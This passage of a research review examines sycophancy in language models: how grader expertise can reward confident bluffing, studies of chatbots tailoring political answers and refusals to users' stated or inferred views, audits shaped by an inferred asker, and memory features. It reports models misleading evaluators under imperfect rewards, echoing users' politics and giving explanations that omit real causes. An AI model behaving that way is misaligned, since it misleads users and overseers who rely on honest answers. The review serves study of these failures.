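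In training, a grader's expertise matters because it affects which errors go unpunished. Suppose the model's best guess is right with probability *q*, and the grader notices a wrong answer with probability *d*. An answer earns 1 unless the grader notices an error, in which case it earns 0. Admitting uncertainty earns *u*. A confident guess then earns on average

1 − (1 − *q*)*d*,

and guessing pays whenever this is more than *u*. Let *q* be 0.4 and *u* be 0.6. With a specialist who notices 90% of errors, a guess earns 0.46, so training favours admitting uncertainty. With a layperson who notices 20%, it earns 0.88, so training favours the guess.

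A model that can tell specialist graders from lay graders gets the highest grades by admitting uncertainty to specialists and bluffing to laypeople. If it can't tell them apart, it must treat both alike, and in this example admitting uncertainty scores better than bluffing once specialists give more than two-thirds of the grades. Above that share, hiding the grader's expertise would protect laypeople from bluffing too, but only if the model couldn't infer that expertise from the text.

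Parts of this argument have some support. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators of wrong answers, and that rewarding actual correctness had fewer such effects. That result is about evaluators' weaknesses in general, not differences in their expertise. Models also respond to stated degrees of expertise. In one set of medical results in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by about 36 when a board-certified physician did. But the expert there was endorsing an answer, not asking the question or grading the answer.

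Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, and that models may therefore learn to give less educated users less accurate answers. They didn't test this explanation, and none of these studies shows a model inferring that someone is a layperson and becoming less careful about accuracy as a result. A direct test would compare errors that only a specialist would notice with errors that anyone would notice. If a model exploits a user's lack of expertise, wording that suggests the user is a layperson should make the errors only a specialist would notice more common and leave the others largely unchanged.

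## Political answers when the user's views emerge in conversation

People who ask a chatbot about politics are more likely to start by complaining about a law and saying how they plan to vote than by naming their party. The complaint is an explicit cue to their view of that law and an indirect cue to their views on other subjects. A chatbot can respond by agreeing with the stated view or by guessing the unstated ones. It can also answer some users and refuse others.

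### A scripted user with a random opinion

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 31B. The user's messages were scripted and stayed the same whatever the system replied. The user said hello, explained why the subject was on their mind, gave their view over several messages and thanked the system. On abortion, the strongly conservative user wanted a ban with no exceptions and the strongly liberal user wanted abortion to be legal "full stop", but neither named a party.

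The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they wanted. Timoneda randomly assigned the user's opinion from five levels on abortion, Catalan independence and climate change, three on pineapple on pizza, and two on Nazism (a sympathizer and a neutral user). Each topic also had a condition in which the user went straight to the question. Timoneda ran 50 conversations per condition with each system, and registered the design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

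GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the answers. They classified each answer as a position or a refusal, then scored the positions from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. Even a long, informative answer counted as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either, but a compromise counted as a position if the system presented it as its own view. The judges agreed on 93.9% of the classifications, and Timoneda left the disputed answers out of the main analysis.

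Timoneda checked the judges against human scores only on abortion, hand-scoring 700 answers from an earlier GPT release. The judges found a position in only 145 of those answers, and their scores for the 145 correlated with the human scores at 0.74. That release never argued for restricting abortion, so the check could not test how well the judges score restrictive answers.

### Abortion and Catalan independence

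The table shows how often each system refused and how many points its average answer moved toward the user for each step on the five-level opinion scale. The shifts include only answers that took a position.

| System | Abortion: refused | Abortion: shift per step | Catalonia: refused | Catalonia: shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 96% | 0.51 |
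| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 70% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 35% | 2.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 75% | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | 100% | – |

GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 4.82 for strongly conservative users and 8.40 for strongly liberal ones. Timoneda calls this unequal treatment because liberals got agreement while conservatives got a compromise. But with no earlier conversation, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79, so it moved about 2.0 points toward conservatives and 1.6 toward liberals. Liberals got more agreement mainly because GPT-5.5 started on the liberal side.

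Grok's accommodation was one-sided. When it took a position with strongly conservative users, its answers averaged 0.07, close to a total ban. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 4.05, slightly to the restrictive side of the midpoint. DeepSeek gave liberal answers to everyone except strongly conservative users, for whom it averaged 0.09. Mistral gave liberal answers to every group.

Grok 3, an older release, accommodated both liberal and conservative users. When Timoneda ran the same script on it in February 2026, five months before the main study, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Results for one release may therefore not hold for the next. The Grok 3 data were not part of the registered design, and they can't show whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended the change between releases.

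The shifts are uncertain for systems that usually refused. Claude's shift on abortion is based on 65 answers and Grok's on 122, and the conversations in which a system answered may differ from those in which it refused. In an extreme test, Timoneda assigned every refusal the score that would most weaken the result. GPT-5.5's shifts on abortion (at least 0.32 per step) and Catalan independence were still positive, as was DeepSeek's on Catalan independence. No other shift on these two topics passed the test. In a milder test, Timoneda assumed that a user's views could make a system more willing to answer or less willing, but not more willing in some conversations and less willing in others. All the shifts passed that test except Claude's on abortion and Grok's on Catalan independence.

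### Refusal as a form of tailoring

Claude was more willing to give an opinion on abortion to strongly conservative users than to other users. It took a position in 48 of its 139 classified answers to strongly conservative users (35%) but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Claude was not simply agreeing with these users, since some of the 48 answers leaned toward legal abortion and others toward restriction.

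Other systems' willingness to answer also varied with the user's views, but in different ways. Mistral refused abortion questions about 6 percentage points more often for each step the user's views moved toward the conservative end, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek refused them about 3 points more often. On Catalan independence, Grok refused 13 points more often for each step toward supporting it. Gemma gave climate sceptics a position only 52–58% of the time, compared with 96–100% for other users. Users can't notice these differences from their own conversations, because they don't see how the system responds to other people.

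Averages can hide them too. If a system takes a position in a share *a* of its answers, those answers average *m*, and refusals count as neutral (a score of 5), then its overall average is

5 + *a*(*m* − 5).

If refusals are scored as 5, a system that recommends a total ban (*m* = 0) in a fifth of its answers and refuses in the rest would average 4, which looks like a mild lean. If *m* is 5, the average stays at 5 no matter how unevenly the system chooses whom to answer. When Timoneda scored refusals as 5, DeepSeek's shift on abortion fell from 1.53 to 0.36 per step and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02.

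The wording of the script may explain Claude's selectivity better than the user's ideology does. The strongly conservative user says "It's murder, plain and simple" and rejects all exceptions, so a system can raise a specific objection, such as the case of a pregnancy that endangers the woman's life. The strongly liberal user speaks more calmly. Claude took a position at most 5% of the time with moderately conservative users, who wanted restrictions but no ban. Because all 50 strongly conservative users sent identical messages, the experiment can't separate the effect of their opinion from the effect of how they expressed it.

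A system may take a side during a conversation and still refuse the direct question at the end. In an exploratory analysis, the judges scored the systems' replies to the four messages in which the user gave their view on abortion. By the fourth message, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems then refused about three-quarters of the direct questions. Grok argued with strongly liberal users, telling them that abortion needed restrictions.

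Claude's fourth reply to strongly conservative users averaged 2.97, which Timoneda counts as accommodation. However, all of those replies argued for exceptions to an abortion ban, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Arguing for exceptions is disagreement if the user wants none, but a ban with narrow exceptions still scores 1 or 2 on this scale. The low score may therefore partly reflect Claude's objections.

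### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

All six systems went along with the user on pineapple on pizza. Between users who hated it and users who loved it, the average answer to the first question moved by about 3.4 points in Mistral and 8.7 in Grok. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on politics is a policy, not a lack of capacity. The pizza result shows that these systems can pick up a stated preference and follow it. It is less clear that developers chose the political restraint, which could also be a side effect of training. Agreeing with a user's taste in food is also much less of a problem than agreeing with them about a fact.

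Climate change is a better test of whether accommodating users' views distorts facts. On the climate scale, 10 means that warming is mainly caused by humans and a serious threat. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave strongly sceptical and strongly accepting users answers that differed by less than 0.2 points on average. When Gemma answered sceptics, its answers were also close to the consensus.

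Grok averaged 6.78 for strongly sceptical users and 8.35 for strongly accepting ones. In most of its answers to sceptics, Grok accepted that humans cause warming but played down the danger. In about a quarter, it said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Grok averaged 9.64 with no earlier conversation, higher than for either group, so only the gap of about 1.6 points between the groups is clearly due to the users' views. Each push for a direct answer moved Grok's score 0.85 points toward the consensus.

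Every system condemned Nazism as firmly to the sympathizer as to the neutral user, with averages above 9.6 on a scale where 10 is unambiguous condemnation.

### From one opinion to a whole ideology

In most of these results, a system could accommodate the user by repeating an opinion the user had just stated. Two later steps in the script test whether the systems also infer anything the user has not stated.

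In the first, the user asked where they fell on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). The table shows the average placement in the abortion conversations, where the systems had the user's view on that issue and little other information about their politics.

| System | Gave a number (of 250) | Strongly conservative user | Undecided user | Strongly liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 0.33 | 5.00 | 8.44 |
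| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 3.83 | 6.62 | 7.93 |
| Grok 4.3 | 248 | 0.06 | 5.00 | 9.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 167 | 0.08 | 5.00 | 9.93 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 128 | 3.10 | 6.10 | 7.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 124 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 9.98 |

Timoneda calls these placements correct, but the scripted users have no politics beyond the script. Some real opponents of abortion support higher taxes or stricter gun laws. Placing a user at 0.06 means treating one opinion as near-certain evidence of all the others. The climate conversations also required an inference. Grok placed strongly sceptical users at 0.80 and strongly accepting ones at 7.96, while GPT-5.5 gave a number in only four of its 250 climate conversations. The Catalan conversations required no such inference, because their scale ran from unionist to pro-independence.

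Whether a model detects a user's politics and whether it answers differently as a result need separate tests. Gemma, for example, distinguished conservative from liberal users as sharply as any other system, yet it refused to answer any direct question about abortion from either group.

In the second step of the abortion conversations only, the user changed the subject and asked whether people should "just have free access to guns". The user had not mentioned guns before, so a system could accommodate their view only by guessing it. Only Grok's answers moved toward the view that the user's position on abortion would suggest. The shift was 0.27 points for each step on the scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users, or about 1.1 points across the whole scale. The shifts for GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral were between −0.04 and 0.07, and Gemma again refused every time.

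This is the closest the experiment comes to showing sycophancy toward an unstated opinion, but the evidence is weak. The two judges' scores on guns correlated at only 0.40, compared with 0.92 across all topics. Grok's result is no longer statistically significant when Claude is the only judge.

The order of the questions is another problem. The user asked about guns right after asking Grok to place them on the ideological scale, and Grok had given a number in nearly every conversation. Its answer on guns may have followed that label, which an ordinary user would not have asked for. (DeepSeek also gave a number in most conversations but showed no such shift, so the label alone isn't enough to cause one.) Grok had also often answered the abortion question by then, and it may have been staying consistent with its own conservative answers. Asking about guns before abortion and ideology would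 help rule out both explanations.

### Stated opinions and identity labels

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied a user's identity and opinion independently. They started from 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and had a language model turn each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality standards increase new renewable energy projects by 22% but raise manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%.

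Thirteen models commented on each item in four conditions:

| | No opinion | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **No identity** | The news item alone | A first-person argument for the left or right, with no hint of who wrote it |
| **Identity** | A description of the user's political group | The description and an argument |

The groups came from a typology of the American public by the polling organization Pew Research Center, and included "Progressive Left" and "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three models, two of them among the thirteen, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Fu and colleagues measured how far each score moved from the score of the comment the same model wrote when given only the news item.

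When a user states only an identity, the model has no argument to repeat, so it can accommodate the user only by assuming what people in that group think about air-quality rules. Fu and colleagues call this assumption a stereotype because it assigns a group's typical opinion to someone who has not expressed one.

The identity condition makes this inference easier than in an ordinary conversation because the description includes the group's political profile as well as its name. The prompt also states that the model is writing for a user with this background, which a model could reasonably treat as a request to tailor its comment.

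Some models changed their answers more in response to a user's arguments and others more in response to the user's group, and susceptibility to one did not reliably predict susceptibility to the other. A test therefore needs to include both stated opinions and identities to reliably catch models that stereotype users as well as models that echo their arguments. Training a model to resist stated opinions may also not stop it from tailoring its answers to a group, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

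When users revealed both an identity and an opinion, the effects were usually sub-additive, meaning that the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate ones:

shift(identity and opinion) < shift(identity) + shift(opinion).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conservative identity alone moves a comment 2 points to the right, a conservative argument alone moves it 4, and both together move it 5 instead of 6. One possible reason is that the cues overlap, so a conservative argument adds less new information when the user has already been identified as a committed conservative. Another is that a comment already leaning strongly to one side has less room to move.

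Because the effects are sub-additive, blinding a model to one cue reduces the shift by less than that cue causes on its own. In the example, the identity alone moves the comment by 2 points, but deleting it while keeping the argument reduces the shift by only 1 point, from 5 to 4. The argument alone moves the comment by 4 points, but deleting it while keeping the identity reduces the shift by 3, from 5 to 2. The combined shifts are also less certain than the models' starting positions, because judges agreed less about them. Rank correlations between pairs of judges were at least 0.91 for the starting positions but only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shifts caused by identity and opinion together.

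Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The personas changed the models' initial political positions but had little effect on how far users could shift them. Instructing a model to be a centrist may therefore make its default answer more moderate without making it less sycophantic.

### Direct questions and sustained argument

Two studies from Brazil examined political accommodation in Portuguese. In the larger one, *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) told 21 models that the user identified with the left or the right, or told them nothing. The models then rated their agreement with 112 political statements, arranged in 56 left–right pairs, from −2 to +2. A model's position is the average of

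agreement with the right-wing statement − agreement with the left-wing statement,

which runs from −4 to +4. The study's "chameleon index" adds the distance a model moves for a left-wing user to the distance it moves for a right-wing user. All 21 models moved toward the user, and most moved further for right-wing users. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions. The number of parameters explained only about 4% of the differences between models.

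A low index can reflect indiscriminate agreement rather than stable views. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest index, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was. A model that agrees with both statements in a pair scores near zero, and its score is unlikely to change much from user to user.

Press coverage also went further than the evidence. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, an article for the agency that funded the study, La Banca (2026) writes that the models omitted facts and opinions that conflict with the user's viewpoint. But the models in this study could only choose one of five levels of agreement, so they had no opportunity to include or omit facts.

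Soares and colleagues used single questions and did not test whether argument moves a model further. The smaller Brazilian study, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), tested this by having a language model play a user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants. The conversations covered 38 topics, from abortion and the death penalty to vaccines and free will. In the direct version, the user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion. In the indirect version, the user argued for one side and never asked for an opinion. Users who had a position stated it in their first message in both versions.

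A topic counted as sycophantic if the assistant's final position followed whichever side the user took. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% with direct questions and 79% with sustained argument. That is an increase of about 1.6 times, smaller than the two to three times that Nogueira and colleagues describe and Timoneda repeats.

Part of the increase may reflect how the study measured sycophancy. The judge looked for a stated opinion when users asked directly, but when they argued at length, it looked at whether the assistant conceded their points or pushed back. An assistant that concedes several good points might count as having changed sides, even if it would still decline to state an opinion. An assistant that yields to arguments may also be responding to their content rather than tailoring its answer to the user.

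### Fainter cues to politics

All of these experiments gave the model strong evidence of the user's politics, as studies of political questionnaires do with party labels. The text contained an opinion on a political issue, a description of the user's political group, or a statement that the user was on the left or right. None of the experiments tested whether a hobby, favourite singer or writing style would change a political answer. A long conversation history could contain many such cues, and Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that long-term context can make a model mirror the user's viewpoints.

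A single faint cue would probably have a small effect. Suppose a model uses hobbies to estimate that one user is 60% likely to be conservative and another is 40% likely. If it adjusts its answers in proportion to that probability, the gap between the two users' answers will be a fifth of the gap between a user who is certainly conservative and one who is certainly liberal. A fifth of Grok's 1.1-point gap on guns is about 0.2 points. The standard error of Grok's gap was 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on the method, so an experiment of the same size would be very unlikely to detect the effect.

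## What models assume about an asker who says nothing

Studies of accommodation, including the one by Fu and colleagues, often measure it against a baseline prompt that says nothing about the user. *Alignment by Stereotyping* goes further and treats a model's answers to such prompts as its intrinsic "default culture". But even these prompts have a subject, a style and a format, which a model could use to infer who is asking. If it adapts its answer to that inference, the baseline already contains some accommodation.

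A model's assumptions about who is asking matter for political-bias audits, in which researchers give the model a fixed questionnaire and place its answers on a left–right scale. These audits usually put leading models on the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that the scores partly reflect what the models assume about the auditor.

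### Three questionnaires and one changed sentence

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave three questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questionnaires were the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For the panel questions, the researchers also had the answers that Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans gave between 2017 and 2021.

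Each model first answered every question with no introduction from the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 panel questions on which the parties differed most, changing only what the asker said about themselves. One prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

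The table shows the share of the 500 panel questions on which a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

| Asker | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

With the conservative asker, all six models went from answering mostly like Democrats to answering mostly like Republicans. Five of them also crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass Test. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 moved from −1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o, the one model that didn't cross, moved from −1.12 to −0.50.

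At baseline, the models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all 1,540 panel questions, so their left lean doesn't depend on choosing the most partisan ones. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the lean either. On the Political Compass Test, agreeing is right-wing for 36 statements and left-wing for 20, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

However, the models had to reply with a single letter, which forced them to give an opinion. Most of the newer systems Timoneda tested usually refused to take a position on abortion when they could answer freely.

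### The eight-to-one ratio

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative cue moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into another. For example, moving 20% of the answers by two options gives a distance of 0.4. They divided each distance by the largest possible one, so the result runs from 0 to 1.

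Suppose a question has four options, from 1 (most liberal) to 4 (most conservative). Democrats choose them 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, and Republicans 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The distances from a model's single answer are then:

| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

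In the experiment, the progressive cue brought answers 0.010 closer to Democrats on average, and the conservative cue brought them 0.081 closer to Republicans, a shift about eight times as large.

The ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive cue brought the answers no closer to Democrats, so the ratio has no meaningful value. A separate statistical model, based only on the distance from Democrats, gave a ratio of about 13.

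The measure can also miss movement to the left. In the example, a model that switches from option 2 to option 1 for a progressive asker gives a more liberal answer, but its distance from Democrats rises from 0.23 to 0.37 because most Democrats don't choose the most liberal option. This may help explain why the progressive cue hardly changed the average distance but raised the share of answers closer to Democrats by 10–17 percentage points. The conservative cue lowered that share by 28–62 points, so by this simpler measure its effect was roughly three times as large as the progressive cue's, rather than eight times.

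### A researcher with a questionnaire

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the progressive cue adds little because the models already assume an asker who wants liberal answers. To test this, they used the 30 most partisan questions and asked each model to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving its own answer. With no identity in the prompt, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' option 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

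In another test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the reason. The format was therefore an indirect cue, even though the prompt did not mention the asker.

Other experiments suggest that models use format this way. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether various prompts came from a test or from real use. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion. The larger models more often recognized a known test or reasoned about the purpose of the question. If this trend continues in even larger models, removing the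 lettered options may not be enough to make a survey question look like an ordinary one.

Recognizing a test is different from assuming that a particular kind of person is behind it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scores the two separately when it analyses models' reasoning. A model may infer that a question resembles an exam without concluding that the user is testing it. Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation also requires the model to assume that the tester wants liberal answers.

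The evidence for that assumption is mixed. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on average, near the midpoint. They apparently described a researcher who is a centrist but wants to hear the Democratic answer. The models may have interpreted "wants to hear" as meaning the correct or socially acceptable answer. In that case, the 75% may reflect the models' own leanings on the question more than their assumptions about the asker.

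The asker that models assume by default also varies with the prompt. For the everyday questions that Panda and colleagues used, the models typically assumed an educated white man from a city. They often gave no reason for guessing "male", or called it a neutral assumption, but justified guessing "female" by citing traits such as empathy or planning.

A model may also assume no details about the asker until someone asks it for them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes to detect users' demographic groups from models' activations. In conversations without stereotyped content, the probes consistently predicted "no information". This is evidence that models don't assume a detailed demographic profile by default, but it doesn't rule out assumptions about the asker's occupation or politics.

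### Limited room to move

A model that already answers like a Democrat on three-quarters of the questions can't move much further left. The progressive cue raised that share by 10–17 points out of a possible 23–30, and the conservative cue lowered it by 28–62 points out of a possible 70–77. At the midpoints of these ranges, the models moved about half as far left as they could and about 60% as far right as they could. Much of the asymmetry could therefore come from the starting point. A model with liberal leanings of its own that accommodated every asker equally would produce a similar pattern.

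Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their results fit such a ceiling effect. They argue against a fixed ideology because, across the six models, those that were more liberal at baseline moved further toward the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). In their view, a model with firm liberal commitments should resist the conservative cue.

Six models are too few to establish this. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, which just includes zero.

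The two quantities are also partly tied together, because the shift is the difference between the later score and the baseline. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the correlation between a change and its baseline as

corr(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀, *Y*₀) = (*r s*₁ − *s*₀) / √(*s*₀² + *s*₁² − 2*r s*₀*s*₁),

where *Y*₀ is the baseline score, *Y*₁ the later score, *r* the correlation between them, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ their standard deviations. If the two scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the formula gives −0.71. This has misled medical researchers. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with very high blood pressure, a relationship that disappeared under a more appropriate analysis.

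Törnberg and Schimmel's published averages for the 30 most partisan questions allow a rough check. Across the six models, the baseline distance from Democrats correlates at −0.83 with the change under the conservative cue. But the change is calculated from the baseline, so given how spread out the scores are, the correlation would be about −0.57 even if the baseline and later distances were unrelated. The baseline and later distances themselves correlate at −0.55. With only six models, that could easily be chance.

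Even a reliable correlation would not show why the models moved. If every model responded to the conservative cue with the answers it associates with conservatives, all would end up in a similar place, and those that started further left would have moved further. This would happen whether the models were accommodating a conservative asker or playing a conservative character.

### A description of the asker or an instruction

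The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could treat it as a request for a conservative Republican's view. The shift in its answers would then reflect instruction-following rather than sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected the default asker to want Democratic answers, even though the default prompt didn't request them. That doesn't show how the models interpreted the partisan prompt, and Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that instruction-following probably explains part of the shift.

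Fu and colleagues found signs that some models treat a user's identity as a role to play. In six of the 13 models they tested, the rightward shift was smaller for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" than for the less extreme "Committed Conservatives". In the comments, these models wrote about the more extreme group from the outside instead of "speaking from inside the persona".

The best evidence that models aren't only following instructions comes from two other conditions in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. In one, the asker said "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes", naming a conservative think tank. In the other, the researcher worked at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Neither sentence asks for a partisan view, but the answers showed a weaker version of the same asymmetric pattern, so at least part of the shift probably depends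 on who is asking.

Directly comparing the two kinds of wording would help separate these explanations. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, designed such a comparison using questions from a German environmental survey. They told models either "You are a CFO" or "I am a CFO", with similar pairs for other roles, and measured the distance between the answers. If the distance is small, the model responds to a user's self-description much as it does to an assigned role.

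### What the models' own reports can show

The models' statements about what the asker wants to hear don't necessarily explain their answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must ask for something the model couldn't work out from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. Asking a model what the asker wants to hear has the same weakness. The model can guess from a question about gun laws what a pollster wants to hear, even if no such guess played a part in its original answer.

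Models also give explanations that leave out the real cause of their answers. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option always came first in the prompt's examples. The models followed this pattern but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

*Don't Ask* (2026) notes that whether models' self-reports predict their behaviour depends on whether researchers collect both in the same context. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, each model named the expected answer just before giving its own, so the request to name it could have linked the two. The main experiment contained no such request. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore treat the reports as evidence of how models interpret the prompt, not of how they compute their answers. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the assumed asker causes the left lean.

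### Askers without stated politics

If models already assume the asker is a researcher, their answers should change little when the asker claims to be one. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with an asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI models. For each model, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within 5 percentage points of the baseline, and the changes had no consistent direction. This fits their explanation, but the result would be the same if the models ignored any identity unrelated to politics.

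Replacing the researcher with someone else is more informative, because a different asker should move the answers well to the right if the left lean came mainly from accommodating a liberal researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel tried "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework, and a retiree filling in a mail survey. The table shows the average distance from Democrats' answers on the 30 most partisan questions.

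| Model | No identity | Progressive | Conservative | Ordinary American | Student | Retiree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
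| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The ordinary American and retiree personas each moved the answers only about 0.03 away from Democrats on average, compared with 0.47 for the conservative. The student made almost no difference. GPT-5 was the main exception. Its answers moved by 0.14 for the ordinary American, which accounts for most of that persona's average effect. DeepSeek-R1's answers moved slightly closer to Democrats with all three.

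These results count against the idea that the left lean comes mostly from models accommodating an imagined researcher, because most of it remained when the asker was a retiree. They don't rule the idea out, because the questions were still multiple-choice and two of the three personas mentioned a survey, so a model could still have assumed that a pollster had written the questions and would read the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the personas may carry political associations, since any description of an asker suggests something about them.

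Models therefore still assume something about who is asking when the prompt doesn't say. When asked, these models readily described a researcher based on the prompt's format, subject and wording. How much that assumption changes their answers is still uncertain. A better test would put the same policy questions in casual messages without lettered options and check whether the models' answers change along with their descriptions of the asker.

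A prompt that doesn't identify the asker is best treated as one condition among several, not as a neutral measure of a model's views. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the asker's identity and report how the answers change. In training, a model that receives no information about its grader may likewise still assume a particular kind of grader.

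## Evidence from real users, chat histories and memory

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the prompt and chose its cues. In everyday use, a chatbot often receives more than the user's latest message, because the product may add the user's name, facts saved from earlier chats and a long conversation history. These supply many more cues than a single question, and users may not know what was added.

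### What the model receives besides the question

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, describes two ways that ChatGPT keeps information about a user. Custom instructions are a profile that the user writes. Memory consists of notes that ChatGPT saves during conversations and uses in later ones. ChatGPT can save a name even if the user gives it only implicitly. In 2024, the most common note was the user's name, and ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

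Other products draw on more than past chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and Meta's AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

Account details can also reach the model. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address. An email address often contains a full name, which is a far stronger cue than spelling or style. Removing identifying details from the text would not hide a user whose email address the model can see.

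Users can delete ChatGPT's memories or switch the feature off, but they have less control over what it saves. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to store their personas' opinions, they stated them up to ten times and ChatGPT saved nothing. They then argued for abortion rights on the Democratic-leaning account, and after eight messages ChatGPT saved a summary that began "Strongly supports abortion rights". It saved the same persona's support for gun control and diversity programmes after one message each.

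The Republican-leaning account took more work. ChatGPT saved nothing from 11 messages supporting gun rights, though it saved that view immediately after a discussion of abortion. It also saved nothing from 20 messages opposing diversity programmes or 10 expressing concern about vaccination, and it answered many of these with counterarguments. The researchers eventually had to tell it to remember these two views. A stored profile can therefore leave out opinions the user has stated repeatedly, but one account per persona is too few to establish that ChatGPT stores liberal opinions more readily.

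Memory can also turn an indirect cue into an explicit one. If a model infers a user's politics from several conversations and saves the inference as a note, later conversations start with a direct statement of the user's politics, even if the inference was wrong.

### Names swapped on real ChatGPT requests

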